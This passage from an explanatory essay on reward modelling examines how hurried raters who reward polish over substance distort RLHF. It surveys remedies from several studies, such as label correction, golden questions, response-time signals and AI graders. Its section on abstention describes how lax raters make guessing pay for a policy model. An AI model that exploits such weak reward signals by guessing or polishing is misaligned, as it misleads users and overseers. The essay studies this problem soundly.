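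Frankel and colleagues tested the method on a reward model with human labels for 5% of its training pairs. Weaker AI models labelled the rest, and they disagreed with people mostly over features such as length and formatting. The table shows how often the resulting reward models agreed with human choices on new pairs.

| Cheap labels' agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | Partial correction |
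|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (chance) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels did harm when the cheap ones were poor, but correcting the cheap labels worked better than discarding them in nearly every case. This is some evidence against the recommendation, based on the worked model, to drop the hurried ratings.

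The last row is odd, however, because a reward model shouldn't learn anything from labels that agree with people no more often than chance, yet partial correction still gained five points. Some of the improvement in the other rows may therefore have come from a side effect of the training method. The researchers didn't report whether the corrected reward models put less weight on length and formatting. Their cheap labels came from AI models, whose mistakes may differ from those of hurried people.

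The idea has also worked for image generators. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models (2026)* reports the largest gains when the cheap labels differed most from human preferences.

### When to buy only good labels

Whether cheap labels are worth collecting may depend on the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared accurate labels with weak ones that cost a tenth as much, the same ratio as a 2-minute check to a 20-minute one. They first trained a model on the weak labels, then on the accurate ones.

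Buying only weak labels worked best when the budget equalled the price of 64 or fewer accurate labels. A mixture worked best for budgets between 256 and 512 accurate labels, and buying only accurate labels worked best from 1,024 upwards. This suggests that a developer whose budget covers a thousand long checks should consider skipping the short ones.

The tasks were multiple-choice questions and similar problems with known answers, and small AI models produced most of the weak labels, so the thresholds could be very different for preference ratings. Larger models seemed to need fewer accurate labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on one test after training on only ten examples, probably because it already had the knowledge and the examples only had to show it the task. A capable reward model that can read the contract might need only a few accurate ratings to start scoring answers by whether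 they get the notice period right.

### Choosing which answers deserve a long check

A developer could also choose which answers to check instead of picking them at random. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method then sends people some of the pairs where the reward model contradicts GPT-4o's label or agrees with it only weakly.

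On one public dataset, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. Including each human label four times in the training data worked better than including it once or eight times. Removing both this repetition and the filter for doubtful AI labels eliminated almost all of the improvement.

This experiment used ordinary human ratings from the dataset, so it didn't test longer checks. The selection method could also miss the errors that matter most here. If raters and the reward model both score polished answers higher, they will agree on the polished wrong answer about the contract, and the method won't select it for checking.

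The method could even make matters worse, because it reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, without human review. If a reward model were trained on the hurried ratings of the contract answers, its predictions would differ most from the ratings of the minority who chose correctly. Some of those evaluators may have found page 26, and the method might reverse their ratings.

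Other selection methods have a similar weakness. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found that choosing the pairs expected to be most informative works better than choosing at random when the budget is small. But such methods tend to skip pairs the reward model is confident about, and it can be wrong about those. A developer could guard against this by reserving some long checks for a random sample of the current policy's highest-scoring answers. Training makes answers like those more common, so mistakes in their scores do the most damage.

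### Paying raters to check

Longer time limits won't help raters who choose to hurry, but better incentives might. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a bonus for raters who do well on hidden test questions. They conclude that these "golden questions" should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. In an experiment with paid raters, such questions revealed raters' behavior better than the usual attention checks did.

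Their examples of careless rating all involve random choices. *How Humans Help LLMs (2025)* similarly expects unmonitored raters to give random labels to save effort. A rater who saves effort by choosing the more polished answer would be harder to catch. If the polished answer is correct in 80% of the golden questions, this rater scores 80% on them without checking whether any answer is correct.

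A developer could make the plainer answer correct in half of the golden questions, so that raters who always choose the polished answer, or always choose the plain one, would score only 50%. The questions should also be hard enough to require the checking the developer wants. Raters need enough time to do that checking, since even with a bonus they can't read 30 pages in three minutes.

### Rating time as a signal

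Developers could also record how long each rating takes, but interpreting the time is difficult. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis assume in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) that people choose quickly when they have a strong preference. In their model, the score gap between two answers equals the average choice divided by the average time, with one answer counting as +1 and the other as −1. If 70% of raters choose the polished answer, the average choice is 0.4, so the estimated gap is 0.4 if they take one unit of time on average and 0.2 if they take two.

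Treating a faster choice as a stronger preference seems reasonable for comparing images, one of the researchers' tests, because a person can see both at once. It could make the problem worse for the contract question, because raters who look only at the headings finish sooner, and the formula would treat their speed as a sign that the polished answer was much better. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling (2026)* relies on the same link between speed and preference to adapt reward models to new raters.

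The opposite rule, discarding fast ratings, isn't reliable either, since the workers in Beck and colleagues' study were no faster when they were wrong. It might be better to vary raters' time at random and include each rater's time as an input to the reward model. The developer could then use the reward model to predict what a rater with 20 minutes would say. This would require enough training data from raters who had a long time, and the argument for it rests only on the worked model.

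### Teaching the policy to hold back

One way to bring authors' self-screening into training is to score answers so that the policy does better by admitting it doesn't know than by guessing. Suppose an answer earns 1 point if the rater accepts it and loses 3 if the rater rejects it, while "I don't know" scores 0. With perfect raters, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

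Hurried raters weaken this incentive. If they accept every correct answer but also 60% of wrong ones, a wrong answer loses only 0.6 points on average, so answering raises the model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 37.5%. If they accept 75% of wrong answers, guessing always raises the expected score. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, raters accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers.

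Rewarding a model for holding back therefore works best when raters also check answers more carefully. If longer checks mean raters accept only 20% of wrong answers, the threshold for answering rises to about 69%.

### Could raters simply ignore polish?

The best argument against relying on audits is that raters might learn to distrust polish. In the worked model, this leaves a weak reward for substance (0.17) and none for polish. The developer could triple that reward and collect more ratings to average out the noise, so many hurried raters could replace a few careful ones.

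Adding ratings works only if the raters' remaining errors are random. If they all stop reading at the contract's original notice clause, extra ratings won't uncover the amendment.

Developers can also try to remove the influence of polish from the data afterwards. However, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance (2025)* reports that deleting training pairs with biased labels for bold text and lists made a reward model perform substantially worse on a general benchmark.

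### AI graders with time to read

An AI grader could cheaply read all 30 pages of the contract for every answer. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an AI-written and AI-labelled training example costs one or two cents, compared with about $1.30 for a human-labelled one. When the researchers trained three small models on each kind of data, a few hundred dollars' worth of AI data produced most of the available improvement. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at a budget of $13,000, and it never caught up on summarising.

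An AI judge scored the results, so the scores may be biased towards models trained on AI-written answers. The AI data also stopped helping well before the budget reached $1,000, perhaps because all of it came from one generator and one grader. Buying more labels from the same grader may be like hiring more raters who share a preference.

Banerjee and colleagues found that pooling human and AI data didn't beat the better of the two sources alone. They didn't try ABC-Align's approach of using human labels to correct the AI's mistakes. A developer with $1,300 could buy 1,000 ordinary human-labelled examples, or 10,000 AI-labelled examples and about 90 long human checks at ten times the ordinary price. AI graders may therefore make long human checks more affordable, even if they replace most of the short ones.

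### When the auditors are wrong too

Audits can correct hurried ratings only up to the auditors' own standard. In the worked model, auditors who have 20 minutes still give polish half as much weight as substance. An auditor with 20 minutes also can't finish a contract that takes 50 minutes to read, and one who doesn't understand contract law may read the amendment and still miss its importance.

A developer could look for the auditors' blind spots by planting errors in some answers, as OpenAI did with bugs in code, and counting how many the auditors catch. If the auditors catch only a few more than the hurried raters do, the developer should look for different auditors or better tools before paying for more auditing time.

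For some questions, a trusted label is the wrong standard. Coyne points out that OpenAI's researchers selected raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, by how often they agreed with the researchers' own judgements, with 75% agreement as a soft minimum. Selecting raters this way makes sense if they are supposed to apply the researchers' standards, but it would filter out legitimate differences of opinion if the ratings are meant to represent the public's preferences.

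Coyne recommends splitting ratings into dimensions and handling each according to its purpose. A long check is the right way to find out whether an answer gives the correct notice period, but a developer can ask ordinary raters for a quick impression to find out how warm people want the answer to sound.
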